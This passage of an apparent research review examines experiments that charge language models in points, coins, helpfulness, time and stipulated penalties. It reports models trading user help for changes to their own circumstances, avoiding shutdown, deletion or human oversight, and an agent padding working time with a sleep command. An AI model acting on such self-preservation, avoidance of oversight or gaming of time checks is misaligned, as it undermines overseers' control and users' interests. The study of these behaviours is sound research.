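The prompt usually gives the model a reason to value points, with an instruction such as "collect as many points as you can". But this instruction also forbids spending points on useless information, which is the behavior the experimenter wants to measure. A model that spends 2 points on a useless fact has disobeyed. If it refuses, it may only be following the instruction, so the refusal doesn't show that it lacks curiosity.

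A purchase is hard to interpret too. The model may have lost track of its score, or it may have taken the offer as permission, since the person who set the goal also put the fact up for sale.

People in laboratories also follow instructions, but Bennett's participants took their winnings home, so they had a reason to save regardless of what the experimenters wanted. Nobody buys back a model's points the way the experimenter bought back the card in Smith's example.

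The instruction also hides how the number of points charged affects the model's choices. An order to get the highest possible score rules out buying at 1 point just as it does at 10, so a model that always followed it would never buy and would have no switch point. If a model often buys at 1 point and rarely at 10, it is weighing the instruction against something else, and we can learn more from its choices. Leaving the instruction out removes the conflict, but then the model has no reason to save points, so the information is in effect free.

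A better solution is to let the points decide something later in the task. Suppose that the model will have to solve a puzzle at the end, that each remaining point buys one attempt, and that each attempt succeeds 30 percent of the time regardless of the others. With *n* points left, the chance of solving the puzzle is 1 − 0.7ⁿ. Spending one of those points on a useless fact lowers this chance by:

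0.3 × 0.7ⁿ⁻¹

A model with ten points would lose 1.2 percentage points by buying the fact, one with three would lose 14.7, and one with a single point would lose the full 30. A model that is sensitive to this loss should therefore buy less readily as its points run down, even if the price stays at one point. If the points only add up to a score, each is worth the same however many the model has left.

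The model must still be motivated to solve the puzzle, and it probably is because the prompt tells it to. But the instruction is now about the puzzle, and the experimenter can tell the model that it may spend its points however it likes. Buying the fact is then allowed but still uses up points.

### Four rooms and 200 coins

In *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, Tagliabue and Dung (2025) charged Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet for access to text that the models had no practical need to read. The experiment was meant to test whether a model's preferences could serve as a measure of its welfare.

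They began by asking each model 300 times, in three wordings, what it would like to talk about. When asked what they would *most* like to discuss, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 repeatedly named consciousness and understanding, while Sonnet 3.7 named AI, creativity and language. The researchers then wrote 20 letters on each model's favourite topics and put them in one room of a simulated building. Three other rooms each held 20 letters, with coding problems in one, repetitive tasks in another and criticism of the model in the last.

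Each model first toured the rooms and saw how every letter began. It could then enter a room, read a letter, go back to the hallway or wait, and it replied to every letter it read. The prompt described the model only as "an AI agent reading letters". A session lasted 20 minutes, or 10 for Sonnet 3.7, which nearly always stopped exploring within seven minutes.

Every model had ten sessions in each of three conditions. In one, it explored freely. In another, after it had read four letters, a message said that entering a room now cost coins and that it had received 200 coins as a gift. Its preferred room cost 20 coins, the coding and repetitive rooms 10 each, and the room of criticism 2. In the third condition, the model started with no coins and earned them by entering rooms. Its preferred room paid 2 coins, the coding and repetitive rooms 10 each, and the room of criticism 20.

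| Model | Condition | Letters read | Preferred letters | Critical letters | Average share preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4 | Free | 10.7 | 4.6 | 2.0 | 42.0% |
| Opus 4 | Entry costs coins | 16.6 | 6.0 | 4.4 | 36.4% |
| Opus 4 | Entry earns coins | 11.1 | 3.6 | 3.3 | 32.7% |
| Sonnet 4 | Free | 17.4 | 9.8 | 2.3 | 54.7% |
| Sonnet 4 | Entry costs coins | 13.7 | 3.8 | 3.6 | 27.7% |
| Sonnet 4 | Entry earns coins | 10.1 | 2.5 | 4.6 | 24.9% |
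| Sonnet 3.7 | Free | 10.2 | 2.7 | 2.4 | 26% |
| Sonnet 3.7 | Entry costs coins | 12.2 | 3.3 | 2.8 | 27% |
| Sonnet 3.7 | Entry earns coins | 11.8 | 2.3 | 5.8 | 19% |

These averages come from the individual sessions and sometimes differ from the ones Tagliabue and Dung print. For Opus 4 with entry fees, they print averages of 3.5 coding letters, 3.1 repetitive ones and 4.0 critical ones, but the ten sessions average 2.4, 3.6 and 4.4. They also print average earnings of 120 coins, but the sessions average 110. The shares of preferred letters are correct.

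Only Sonnet 4 clearly changed which letters it read once entry cost coins. Its share of preferred letters halved, a large fall even compared with the variation between sessions. Opus 4's share fell by less than 6 points, which could easily be chance, since individual sessions ranged from 25 to 56 percent without fees and from 25 to 50 percent with them. Opus 4 also read more preferred letters with fees, because it read more letters of every kind. Without fees, one in four of the letters Sonnet 3.7 read was a preferred one, the same as random choice would give. It therefore had no real favourite, and its results can't show whether a price would overcome a preference.

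Rewards had a stronger effect than fees. Every model's share of preferred letters was lowest when entry earned coins, and in that condition both Sonnet models read more criticism than anything else. Sonnet 3.7 averaged 1,150 coins by going in and out of the best-paying room. In one session it earned 1,842, which takes more than 90 entries in ten minutes. Opus 4 was less consistent. In one session it wrote that it had to resist the temptation to accumulate coins, and it stayed in the hallway. In another it repeatedly entered and left the room of criticism and ended with 306 coins.

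The models collected coins although nobody had told them to and the coins bought nothing, so a model can pursue points without being instructed to. A habit from training or an imitation of typical players could explain this. It is less clear how much the models would give up for coins. Sonnet 3.7 kept collecting them after wrongly concluding that no letters were left, so as far as it knew, it was no longer giving up any reading.

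### Why the entry fees were hardly a price

Entering all four rooms once costs 42 coins and opens all 80 letters, so the 200 coins given to the model would pay for this four times. The lowest balance in the session records is 128 coins for Opus 4 and 158 for Sonnet 3.7. Opus 4 spent an average of 46 coins in the eight sessions with a recorded balance, and Sonnet 3.7 spent 27. The budget therefore did not limit these two models. The table for Sonnet 4 has no balances, but that model sometimes paid to enter its preferred room repeatedly without reading anything, so it may have come closer to running out.

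The fee also bought entry and not letters. For 20 coins a model could read all 20 of its preferred letters, at 1 coin each. If it was already in the room when the fees began, it could go on reading there for nothing. One Opus 4 session ended with 198 coins, so the model had paid for a single entry to the room of criticism. It nevertheless read four of its preferred letters, and these must have been free. Three Sonnet 3.7 sessions that began in the preferred room ended with 178 coins. The 22 coins spent would pay for one entry to each of the other three rooms, so the model may never have paid for its preferred letters in those sessions either. (They would also pay for the preferred room and the room of criticism.)

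Tagliabue and Dung acknowledge in a footnote that they gave the models no reason to spend or save the coins, and never explained what the coins were for or how many counted as a lot. They add that models might behave differently if costs had direct consequences.

When a model has coins to spare and nothing else to buy, paying 20 coins is no greater sacrifice than paying 2. The researchers still find it noteworthy that models kept reading letters from a room that cost ten times as much as the cheapest one.

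The models' responses suggest that the idea of a price affected them more than their balance did. Opus 4 sometimes acted as if it had run out of coins, even though the software showed it that it had plenty. Sonnet 4 didn't understand that it could pay once and keep reading. If it thought that every preferred letter cost 20 coins, then 200 coins would buy only ten, and saving would have been sensible. This mistake may help explain why Sonnet 4 reacted most strongly to the fees. Like the Claude model that Cognition observed, it may have been responding to an imagined shortage.

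The experiment also needed a placebo message after the fourth letter, since the announcement of fees interrupted the session and the interruption itself could have affected the model's behavior. In another part of the same study, Tagliabue and Dung gave models a wellbeing questionnaire, scored from 42 to 294, and added irrelevant material to the prompt, such as a request to answer in a code block or to dislike cats. Opus 4's average score rose by 16 to 26 points with each of the five additions.

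### Points spent on finding the better option

Psychologists have a way to measure how many points people will give up to learn something. They use a gambling game called the horizon task, in which the player chooses between two slot machines. Each machine gives a random number of points that varies around its own average. *Random Exploration is Random* (2026) describes a version in which the two averages differ by between 4 and 30 points. The game fixes the first four choices, so the player sees either two results from each machine or three from one and one from the other. The player then chooses freely, once in a short game and six times in a long one.

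Players have the same information at the first free choice in both kinds of game, but in long games they are more likely to pass up the machine that looks better and try the other. They give up points, on average, to find out more.

A simplified example shows why this can be worth doing. Suppose that machine A always pays 50 points. Machine B always pays either 40 or 56, with equal probability, so a single try reveals which. The first try pays 48 on average, which is 2 less than A. After it, the player can use whichever machine is better, for an average of ½ × 56 + ½ × 50 = 53 points a turn. With *n* free choices, the expected gain from starting with B is:

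−2 + 3(*n* − 1)

In a short game, trying B loses 2 points. In a game with six choices, it gains an expected 13 points, because the player gives up 2 points and can expect to make 15 on later turns. The information is therefore instrumental, and even a player with no curiosity should try B.

The short game comes closer to a test of curiosity, since the player can't use anything they learn. But someone who picks the less familiar machine there may be hoping for a high payout, or may have made a mistake. Researchers control for these possibilities by comparing long games with short ones. If curiosity about useless facts affects both equally, the comparison removes its effect too.

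Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, ran the horizon task on Centaur, a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 that its developers had trained further on people's choices in 160 experiments, including this task. Centaur predicted people's next choices about as well as a standard psychological model did. But when it played by itself, the number of choices left did not affect its play the way it affects people's, and it did not improve as much as they do over the course of a game.

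The difference arises because a model predicting the next choice is given the person's actual earlier choices. When it plays alone, it is given only its own earlier choices, so its errors can build up. In curiosity experiments, a model trained to imitate people may therefore not match how much they will give up for information, even in a task it was trained on.

Other slot-machine experiments distinguish between trying a worse-looking option at random and deliberately choosing it because less is known about it, which is called directed exploration. *Comparing Exploration-Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans* (2025) found that models that answered without first reasoning explored more randomly and less deliberately than people did. Letting them reason increased directed exploration and reduced the points they lost. In a game with two machines whose payouts stayed steady, some reasoning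 models, especially Gemini, played much like people. But with four machines whose payouts changed over time, even the reasoning models did almost no directed exploration.

The instructions also matter. *Exploration with Foundation Models* (2025) reports that GPT-4, now an old model, often settled early on a worse option when the prompt gave it only a general objective. The researchers also tried a prompt that explicitly told it to explore. If a model explores only when told to, its exploration is as hard to interpret as a refusal to spend points it was told to collect.

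Reasoning probably helps because it lets a model plan ahead and work out that the information will earn back the points given up for it. The same reasoning should make the model less likely to give up points for information that won't earn them back. A model could therefore do well in the horizon task and still turn down every useless fact, so its results there can't be used to measure curiosity.

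### Giving up helpfulness

It may be better to make a model give up some helpfulness to users, rather than points, in exchange for information. Developers train models to be helpful long before any experiment begins, so experimenters don't have to say in the prompt that helpfulness matters. Vasconcelos and colleagues similarly made their starlings hungry before offering them a choice.

Anthropic has begun to test whether its models would trade helpfulness or harmlessness for changes to their own circumstances. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on the model's abilities and safety, describes interviews in which researchers asked the model what it would like changed about its circumstances. The researchers then had it repeatedly choose between two situations. In one, Anthropic made a change the model had suggested. In the other, the model helped somebody or refused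 a harmful request, with minor, moderate or major consequences.

Mythos Preview preferred the change for itself over a minor act of help, such as saving a user several hours of work, 83 percent of the time, compared with 80 percent for Claude Opus 4.6 and 45 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6. When the alternative was refusing to help with a minor harm, such as an insulting message, Mythos Preview chose the change only 12 percent of the time, and all the models fell between 8 and 20 percent. The results also depended on which change was offered. On average, the five models chose the ability to form lasting relationships over a minor act of help 88 percent of the time, but chose the ability to end a conversation only 23 percent of the time.

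The models' choices thus depended on what they would be giving up, as we would expect if it mattered to them. But the choices were hypothetical. No user lost several hours, and Anthropic did not make or withhold a change because of an answer. The loss of helpfulness is therefore only a stated cost, and the benefit is also only stated.

The framing also had a large effect. With a neutral question, Mythos Preview chose the change over minor help 59 percent of the time. This rose to 83 percent when the prompt began by saying that it came from Anthropic's welfare team, and to 91 percent with a note that training may lead models to undervalue their own welfare. (One sentence in the system card reverses the last two figures, but the order given here fits the headline result and the pattern in the other models.) Ordinary rewording had little effect. When Anthropic asked each question 30 times with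 different wordings and orders, Mythos Preview departed from its most common answer only 8 percent of the time.

Anthropic notes that it did not directly train the model to want these changes. That desire may still come indirectly from training. Eleos AI Research, an outside organisation, interviewed two earlier versions of the model and found that the model's beliefs about itself closely matched what Anthropic had written about Claude's nature in its constitution, which Anthropic uses in training.

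Later models have shifted in different directions. Anthropic's June *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 reported that Mythos 5 was somewhat more willing than earlier models to put helpfulness ahead of its own circumstances. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5, by contrast, was more willing than earlier models to trade helpfulness for changes to its own situation. Anthropic's July *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reported a shift in the model's requests, which more often gave priority to having a say, for instance in the development of its successor. An experimenter who charges in helpfulness would therefore have to measure how much each new model values it.

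A curiosity experiment could impose a real loss by giving the model a user's task and a limited number of steps, and letting it use some of those steps to learn a fact the user doesn't need. Learning the fact would then mean doing less for the user. The fact might be about the model itself, since Eleos found that Mythos Preview consistently asked for more self-knowledge. The model's choice here would be more reliable evidence than a hypothetical one, because Eleos also found that its reported preferences among harmless tasks only weakly predicted which ones it would do. For example, it said it preferred creative and complex tasks but did not choose them over concrete and simple ones.

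Spending a user's steps would still be a kind of disobedience, but another result from Eleos suggests how to reduce that problem. Mythos Preview wrote cheerful corporate prose without protest when instructed to. When told that the user didn't care whether the work got done, it declined many of these requests, though it did not do this with other mundane tasks. Its obedience had been hiding a reluctance to write this kind of prose. An experimenter could likewise tell a model that nobody minds how many points it has left at the end, while still letting it spend those points on attempts at a later puzzle. If the model then refused to buy a useless fact, it would be harder to argue that it was only following orders.

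## Does a model lose anything by finishing later?

Making people wait for information is easy, because it requires no money, food or heat. In the spring of 2020, a team based mainly at Columbia University used waiting to study curiosity about COVID-19 (Abir, Marvin and colleagues, 2022, *An energizing role for motivation in information-seeking*). The team showed 5,376 people in the United States a series of questions about the virus, household tips and trivia. For each question, people could say that they already knew the answer, skip the question, or wait 4, 8, 12 or 16 seconds to see the answer. They knew that the task would take 300 seconds whatever they chose.

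Skipping questions therefore didn't let anyone leave sooner, but waiting was still dull, since people saw only an ellipsis until the answer appeared. It also used up time they could have spent on other questions. Ignoring reading time, 300 seconds is enough for 75 answers at 4 seconds each, but only 18 at 16 seconds. The researchers excluded 335 people who had switched to other applications more than five times, which makes sense because someone who reads email during the wait gives up little to get the answer.

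People were less likely to wait when the wait was longer. In an earlier version of the paper, *Rational Curiosity and Information-Seeking in the COVID-19 Pandemic*, each extra second lowered the log-odds of waiting by 0.07, so going from 4 to 16 seconds multiplied the odds by about 0.43. However, the information may have been useful to them. People waited more often for answers that others had rated as useful, even when the questions were trivia, so Abir and colleagues doubt that people want trivia purely for its own sake.

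### Why a pause costs a model nothing

Suppose we offer a language model the same choice, and the software waits 16 seconds before sending the answer. A model computes only while it is reading or writing text. *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World* (Wang, Bai et al., 2025) calls the time in between the standby state. When the answer arrives, the model's input is the question, its own reply and the answer, whether there was no delay or one of 16 seconds or 16 days. The model can't get bored during the wait, and it misses nothing it could have done in that time. If it skips the question anyway, it must be responding to the words "wait 16 seconds".

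The pause is an example of clock time, which passes outside the model. A model can detect it only from a timestamp, a clock tool or an estimate based on the amount of text. An experimenter could instead delay a model by adding steps, such as tool calls, before its task ends. The model can count these steps because each one adds text to its context window. The prompt can also give a later date for an outcome, such as a payment next month. The model can read the date, but the conversation usually ends long before it arrives.

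### Do models notice the time?

A model that knows how fast it writes could estimate how long a text took from its length. Wang, Bai and colleagues tested part of this ability by showing six open models 300 pairs of chatbot replies and asking which reply in each pair had taken longer to generate. The prompt explained that the same model had written both at a constant speed. The models were right 67 to 92 percent of the time. The researchers then added timestamps that showed the longer reply taking less time. The two reasoning models followed the timestamps at least 98 percent of the time, but Qwen 2.5 7B did so only 27 percent of the time.

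Agents often look up the time when they need it. *Can Agents Keep Up with Time?* (2026) tested agents on conversations that resumed after a break. Four reasoning models used a clock tool in 93.5 percent of their responses when the prompt left out the date, compared with 17.9 percent when the prompt included it.

Without such help, even recent agents misjudge how long they have worked. In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) asked three agents how long they had spent on 23 finished tasks. The agents' estimates were fairly accurate when they could see timestamps and other clues in their records. Without these clues, GPT-5.6 Sol's typical error grew from a factor of 1.07 to 5.38, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 were typically off by a factor of about 2.6.

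In their main experiment, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko told the agents to work on a task for a set time, from about a minute to 60 hours. Astra finished within 5 percent of the requested time in 63 percent of its runs, Sol in 39 percent and Fable in 4 percent. However, in 14 of the 158 runs that the researchers could classify, Astra appeared to finish working and then ran a command that made the computer sleep.

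This doesn't show that Astra is patient. For a person, waiting an hour takes 60 times as long as waiting a minute, but an agent can wait out either with one sleep command, which adds about the same few words to its context. Astra had also been told to keep going for the full time.

The agents mostly overestimated how long a task would take, and 83 percent of Sol's forecasts were too high. A model offered a fact for "as long as it takes to look it up" may therefore refuse because it overestimates the delay. By contrast, the models that Lin and colleagues tested underestimated how many tokens they would use.

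An experimenter could test more cleanly whether the amount of elapsed time matters by borrowing a design from *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (2025). Its conversations come in versions that differ only in the time gap before the last user message. If a model chooses differently between versions, the reported gap must be the reason. The design was originally used to test whether agents realize that their information is out of date. According to Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, they often don't, even with timestamps.

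### Acting under a deadline

When there is a deadline, a model may lose whatever it hasn't finished in time. In *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues*, Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar (2026) had two copies of a model negotiate a job offer within four, five or six minutes. The software ran the clock as if the copies were speaking at 150 words a minute, and the prompt included this rule.

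The chat version of GPT-5.1 reached a deal in 4 percent of negotiations when the prompt gave only the total time, and in 32 percent when every message also showed the seconds remaining. With a limit of five to nine turns and no clock, it reached a deal 98 to 100 percent of the time.

The model could negotiate, and it had enough turns to do so under the time limit, where negotiations averaged about seven messages. But it handled a limit on turns much better than a limit on seconds. The researchers caution that the two limits aren't perfectly matched. For example, a long message uses up no more of a turn limit than a short one.

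The countdown may also have worked partly because it sounded urgent. In another version, each message came with a reminder that the deadline was approaching and that the agent should act urgently. This reminder did not include the time left, yet it led to more deals than the countdown did. A model that refuses to wait for a useless answer might likewise be responding to a countdown's tone more than to the time it shows.

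Telling agents to work out the remaining time before each message raised the GPT-5.1 chat model's deal rate from 2 to 36 percent, but GPT-5 mini's rate fell from 16 to 14 percent. Experimenters therefore can't assume that a model told about a deadline will keep track of it, or that asking it to do so will help.

Some agents seem to investigate their own deadlines. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko cite an investigation of agents that used an external "heartbeat" to find out when their runs would end. These agents are believed to come from internal OpenAI runs. An agent with unfinished work has an obvious use for this information, so seeking it is not evidence that the agent dislikes finishing late.

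### Would a model rather have its reward sooner?

Economists measure people's impatience by offering them a smaller reward soon or a larger one later. *Does cross-modal discounting generalize to non-WEIRD cultures?* (2025) describes a widely used test with 27 such choices. A typical one is between $80 today and $85 in 157 days. Researchers then fit the choices to a formula for how much a delayed reward is worth today:

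*V* = *A* / (1 + *kD*)

Here *A* is the amount, *D* is the delay in days, and *k* is the discount rate, which is higher for more impatient people. The formula describes a hyperbolic curve, in which value falls quickly at first and then more slowly.

Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, used this test with language models and found discount rates below 0.005, compared with about 0.013 for people. $100 in 30 days is worth about $72 today at a rate of 0.013 and about $87 at a rate of 0.005.

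The models thus looked more patient than people, but a model that ignores the dates and picks the larger number would look patient too. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) checked whether models choose the later reward more often when it is larger or arrives sooner. Most models, including several that reason before answering, did not show this pattern. *Utility Engineering* (2025) reports that GPT-4o's choices closely fit a hyperbolic curve, as people's choices often do, but its main analysis excluded models whose choices didn't form a consistent curve.

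GPT-4o may have learned this curve from people's writing. Its training data may also have included descriptions of the tests, since researchers often reuse well-known questions. For example, *Behavioral Economics of AI* (2026) asks models to choose between $100 in 30 days and $110 in 31 days, a question based on a 2002 review of research on people.

Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*, found more signs of imitation. They asked 12 models to choose between a payment in one week and 20 cents in four weeks. The earlier payment fell from 20 cents to 13, and the models had to say at what amount they would switch to the later one. DeepSeek's reasoning model and Grok 3 mini became more patient when told to be future-oriented and less patient when told to imagine living through a disaster. Some other models gave the same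 answer whatever the prompt, and GPT-4o's answers were scattered.

One model, apparently from DeepSeek, switched to the later payment when the sooner one fell to 14 cents. It first said 6 extra cents were worth three more weeks of waiting. When the researchers asked how it knew, it said it had no sense of time or use for money and had relied on "a model of common human decision-making". This may be true, but training also teaches models how to talk about themselves, so its answer is weak evidence. The shifts caused by the prompts are stronger evidence, because neither payment ever arrived and only the description had changed.

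The models' discount rates were lower than people's, which simple imitation of the average person would not explain. The models may have learned from financial advice that waiting is sensible, or they may have mostly compared the amounts. Neither explanation requires that the models lose anything by waiting.

Rios-Sialer and colleagues also found internal activity in a small Qwen model that represented how far ahead the model was planning. Changing this activity more than tripled the model's relative odds of favouring a long-term answer over a short-term one. This doesn't show that the model itself is impatient, because it would need the same internal activity to predict what a patient or impatient person would say.

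The researchers also tested whether models understand that a reward can come too late. They offered $20,000 in six months or at least $100,000 in ten years, and only the six-month payment would arrive before the deadline. The small Qwen model chose the ten-year payment about half the time, and its choice depended mostly on the order of the options. Of 30 models, only leading commercial ones, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and the Claude models, chose the six-month payment 95 to 100 percent of the time. A model that can't recognize when a reward comes too late is unlikely to respond sensibly when getting information would make it miss a deadline.

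### Charging in steps

Requiring extra steps is the best way to charge a model time for information. The experimenter can state exactly how many extra steps the model must take to get a fact, and the software can enforce a limit that stops the model from finishing its task.

Suppose that an agent has to find a key, which is equally likely to be in any of ten drawers. It can open one drawer per step, and before starting it can spend two steps on a useless fact. Without a step limit, it finds the key after an average of 5.5 steps, or 7.5 if it gets the fact first. It always succeeds, so the fact only makes it later. A limit changes this:

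| Step limit | Chance of success without the fact | Chance of success with the fact | Loss in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| 11 | 100% | 90% | 10 |
| 10 | 100% | 80% | 20 |
| 6 | 60% | 40% | 20 |

The fact delays the search by two steps in every row. This doesn't affect the agent's chance of finding the key when the limit is 12, but lowers it by 20 percentage points when the limit is 10. The agent therefore loses something only if the delay lowers that chance. As with a token cap or points that buy attempts at a puzzle, this loss matters to the model only if it wants to succeed at the task in its prompt.

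As in the test with a larger context window, an experimenter could offer the fact both when it costs something (a limit of 10) and when it doesn't (a limit of 12). If the agent refuses equally often in both cases, it may dislike being late or just have a habit of finishing quickly. The extra steps should contain very little text, such as a one-word command to wait. Otherwise the agent also gives up tokens and context space, and the experimenter can't tell which cost affected its choice.

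It would be less useful to copy the Columbia study by giving a model 30 steps to spend on answers that take one to four steps each. A longer wait would only leave fewer steps for other answers, whereas in the search for the key, the steps have another use. A model that didn't want any of the answers would lose nothing by waiting, so it might wait for some of them just to use up its steps.

Finishing later might still matter to a model if a user is waiting. Wang, Bai and colleagues found that models gave shorter answers when users said they were in a hurry. But the users also asked for quick answers, so the models may have just been following instructions. An experimenter could leave out that request and have a real person wait for the result. Taking longer would then make the model less helpful to that person, and the delay would matter only because it matters to the user.

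## What do stipulated penalties such as pain, shutdown or less computing power show?

A stipulated penalty is a harm that the experimenter threatens in the prompt for a particular choice but does not carry out. For example, an experimenter could tell a language model that opening the sealed box will hurt, and see whether it opens the box anyway. Threats require no resources and can be as severe as the experimenter likes, but the delivered cost is always zero. The term with *d* therefore disappears from the earlier equation, and the penalty can affect the model's choice only through *s*, the weight on the stated cost.

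Many models nevertheless give up points to avoid these penalties, and some do so more often as the threat gets worse.

### Points against pain

The method comes from research on animals. In one experiment, hermit crabs received electric shocks inside their shells. On average, they left good shells at 17.7 volts and poor ones at 15 volts. A simple reflex wouldn't depend on the quality of the shell, so the crabs seem to have weighed the shock against what they would lose by leaving.

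In *Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?*, Keeling, Street and colleagues (2024) turned this idea into a text game. The model must answer with a single digit, 1, 2 or 3, and gets that many points. The goal stated in the prompt is to maximize points, but under the game's rules, choosing 3 also brings "a momentary feeling of pain". One version rates this pain from 1 to 10, where 10 is the worst pain imaginable, and another uses eight labels from "extremely mild" to "excruciating".

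A model that only maximizes points should choose 3, while one that avoids the pain can choose 2 and score one point less. Choosing 1 makes no sense in either case. The researchers ran nine models 50 times at each pain intensity. Without any penalty, all nine chose 3 every time, which shows they could follow the basic rules.

The models differed greatly in how they responded to numerical pain ratings. The table gives the percentage of runs in which each of six models chose 3.

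| Pain rating | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 100 | 100 | 30 | 0 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 96 | 100 | 40 | 22 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Command R+ | 98 | 98 | 98 | 100 | 86 | 24 | 35 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 98 | 96 | 88 | 64 | 68 |
| GPT-4o mini | 28 | 30 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
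| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Keeling and colleagues summarized each model's choices with a logistic regression, which has the same form as the earlier equation:

log(*P* / (1 − *P*)) = *b*₀ + *b*₁ × intensity

*P* is the probability of choosing 3. The slope *b*₁ corresponds to −*s* and is negative if the model chooses 3 less often as the pain gets worse. Setting the left side to zero gives the switch point, −*b*₀ / *b*₁.

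Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a slope of −2.79, so each extra step of pain multiplied its odds of choosing 3 by about 0.06. The counts imply that *b*₀ was about 8.0, which puts the model's switch point at 8.0 / 2.79, or about 2.9. The same calculation gives about 3.2 for GPT-4o and about 6 for Cohere's Command R+. Only these three went from mostly choosing 3 to mostly choosing 2 as the rating rose. Llama 3.1 405B chose 3 less often as the rating rose but still chose it most of the time at the worst pain imaginable. Gemini 1.5 Pro, PaLM 2 and Claude 3 Opus never chose 3.

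Claude's slope was nearly twice as steep as Command R+'s, but this may only mean that Claude answered more consistently.

### What the labels did

Replacing the numbers with verbal labels changed several of these results. GPT-4o had accepted a pain of 2 out of 10 every time, but it avoided "extremely mild" pain in 90 percent of runs. Llama 3.1 405B had chosen inconsistently at the highest ratings, but it accepted "excruciating" pain every time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was more consistent and switched to avoiding pain at "moderate".

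Command R+ accepted "intense" pain but mostly avoided "very intense" and "extremely intense" pain. But when the pain was "excruciating", it went back to choosing 3 in nearly every run. Similarly, Claude 3 Opus refused to play in 38 of 50 runs when the pain was "extremely intense" but in only 4 when it was "excruciating". Keeling and colleagues think the models didn't place "excruciating" correctly on the scale.

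That seems likely to me, and it shows that a stipulated penalty lacks a real consequence. A person who didn't know the word "excruciating" might make the same mistake once, but would then find out what it means. A model can't find out because nothing happens after it chooses, so if the label doesn't affect its choice, nothing else about the penalty will.

Safety training probably explains why some models avoided every level of pain. When Claude 3 Opus refused to play, it wrote that it would not encourage "acts involving self-harm or pain, even hypothetically". This habit would make threatened pain useless as a penalty for seeking information, because a model that avoids any mention of pain will refuse to open the box however curious it is.

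The researchers also tested a reward by attaching pleasure to choosing 2. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never gave up a point for it, and seven of the nine models were more willing to avoid pain than to seek pleasure. Claude 3 Opus refused to play in all 50 runs with "extremely intense" pleasure, and some of its refusals mentioned addictive substances. It seems to have treated pleasure as a sensitive topic rather than a reward it might receive.

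### Weighing pain or following a rule

Another weakness of the game as a test of whether models weigh pain against points is that avoiding the pain always means giving up exactly one point. In the crab experiment, the shells varied as well as the shocks, and the crabs put up with more shock for a better shell. If the points in the game varied too, a model that weighs the two should accept more pain for more points, while a model with a fixed rule, such as "avoid any pain above 3", should not. When only the pain changes, both models would produce the same curve.

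Keeling and colleagues believe that some models have detailed representations of how strongly pain and pleasure motivate people, but they leave open whether these representations motivate the model itself. A model might use them only when a task calls for imitating a human. The researchers consider the models a priority for further investigation, but say the results don't make them "sentience candidates", meaning systems with a realistic enough chance of having feelings that ignoring it would be irresponsible.

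I think the results could support little more than this, and the point about detailed representations may already overstate them slightly, because a model with a fixed rule would need to know only whether the pain was above or below its limit.

### Threats that concern the model

A language model has no body, so pain is a strange penalty to threaten it with. *Beyond Mimicry* (Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck, 2025) kept the game but used penalties that a model could conceivably face. In five versions, choosing 3 would reduce the power of the model's GPUs (the chips it runs on), disable recent abilities such as web search, place it under human oversight, shut it down for a while, or risk the deletion of its weights. In a sixth version, choosing 2 would give the model free time. The researchers tested eight models on all six versions, with 50 runs at each rating from 0 to 10.

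The rating of 0 is a useful addition because the prompt still mentions a penalty, such as shutdown, but the rating means that there will be none. A model that understands the offer should choose 3. If it doesn't, it must be reacting to something other than the amount of the penalty.

GPT-4o seems to have failed this check for shutdown. Its slope was −0.40 and its switch point was −5.56, so the log-odds of choosing 3 at a rating of 0 were −0.40 × 5.56, or about −2.2. That means it chose 3 about 10 percent of the time. In Keeling and colleagues' game, GPT-4o had chosen 3 in all 50 runs when the prompt didn't mention a penalty. It evidently gave up points because of the word "shutdown" or the sentence around it, even when the shutdown would last no time.

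Claude Opus 4.1 passed the same check when the penalty was deletion. It chose 3 when there was no chance of deletion and stopped choosing it when there was any. Claude Sonnet 4.5 stopped choosing 3 only when the risk reached 5 out of 10, which the researchers read as a 50 percent chance.

The next table gives the switch points for five models, with a dash where the rating had no clear effect. A switch point above 10 is off the scale, so the model mostly chose 3 even at the worst rating.

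| Model | Less GPU power | Restricted abilities | Oversight | Shutdown | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.27 | 6.30 | 7.34 | −5.56 | 3.89 |
| GPT-5 | 16.42 | 15.97 | – | 12.32 | 4.14 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.42 | 4.58 | 3.83 | 2.99 | 4.50 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | – | – | – | – | 0.50 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.58 | 5.15 | 8.45 | 0.49 | 1.05 |

The models' choices varied widely when the penalty was reduced GPU power. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o gave up a point to avoid a small reduction, while Gemini 2.5 Pro did so only for a fairly large one. GPT-5 chose 3 almost regardless of the rating.

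Claude Opus 4.1 made the same choice at every level of GPU loss, which could mean either that it always ignored the threat or that it always avoided it. Mikaelson and colleagues describe the Claude models as reluctant to give up points, which suggests that Opus 4.1 ignored the threat. But they also report that it chose 3 more often at one rating in a later version of the test, which would be impossible if it had already been choosing 3 every time. If it was avoiding 3 throughout, then it too gave up a point even when the threatened reduction was zero.

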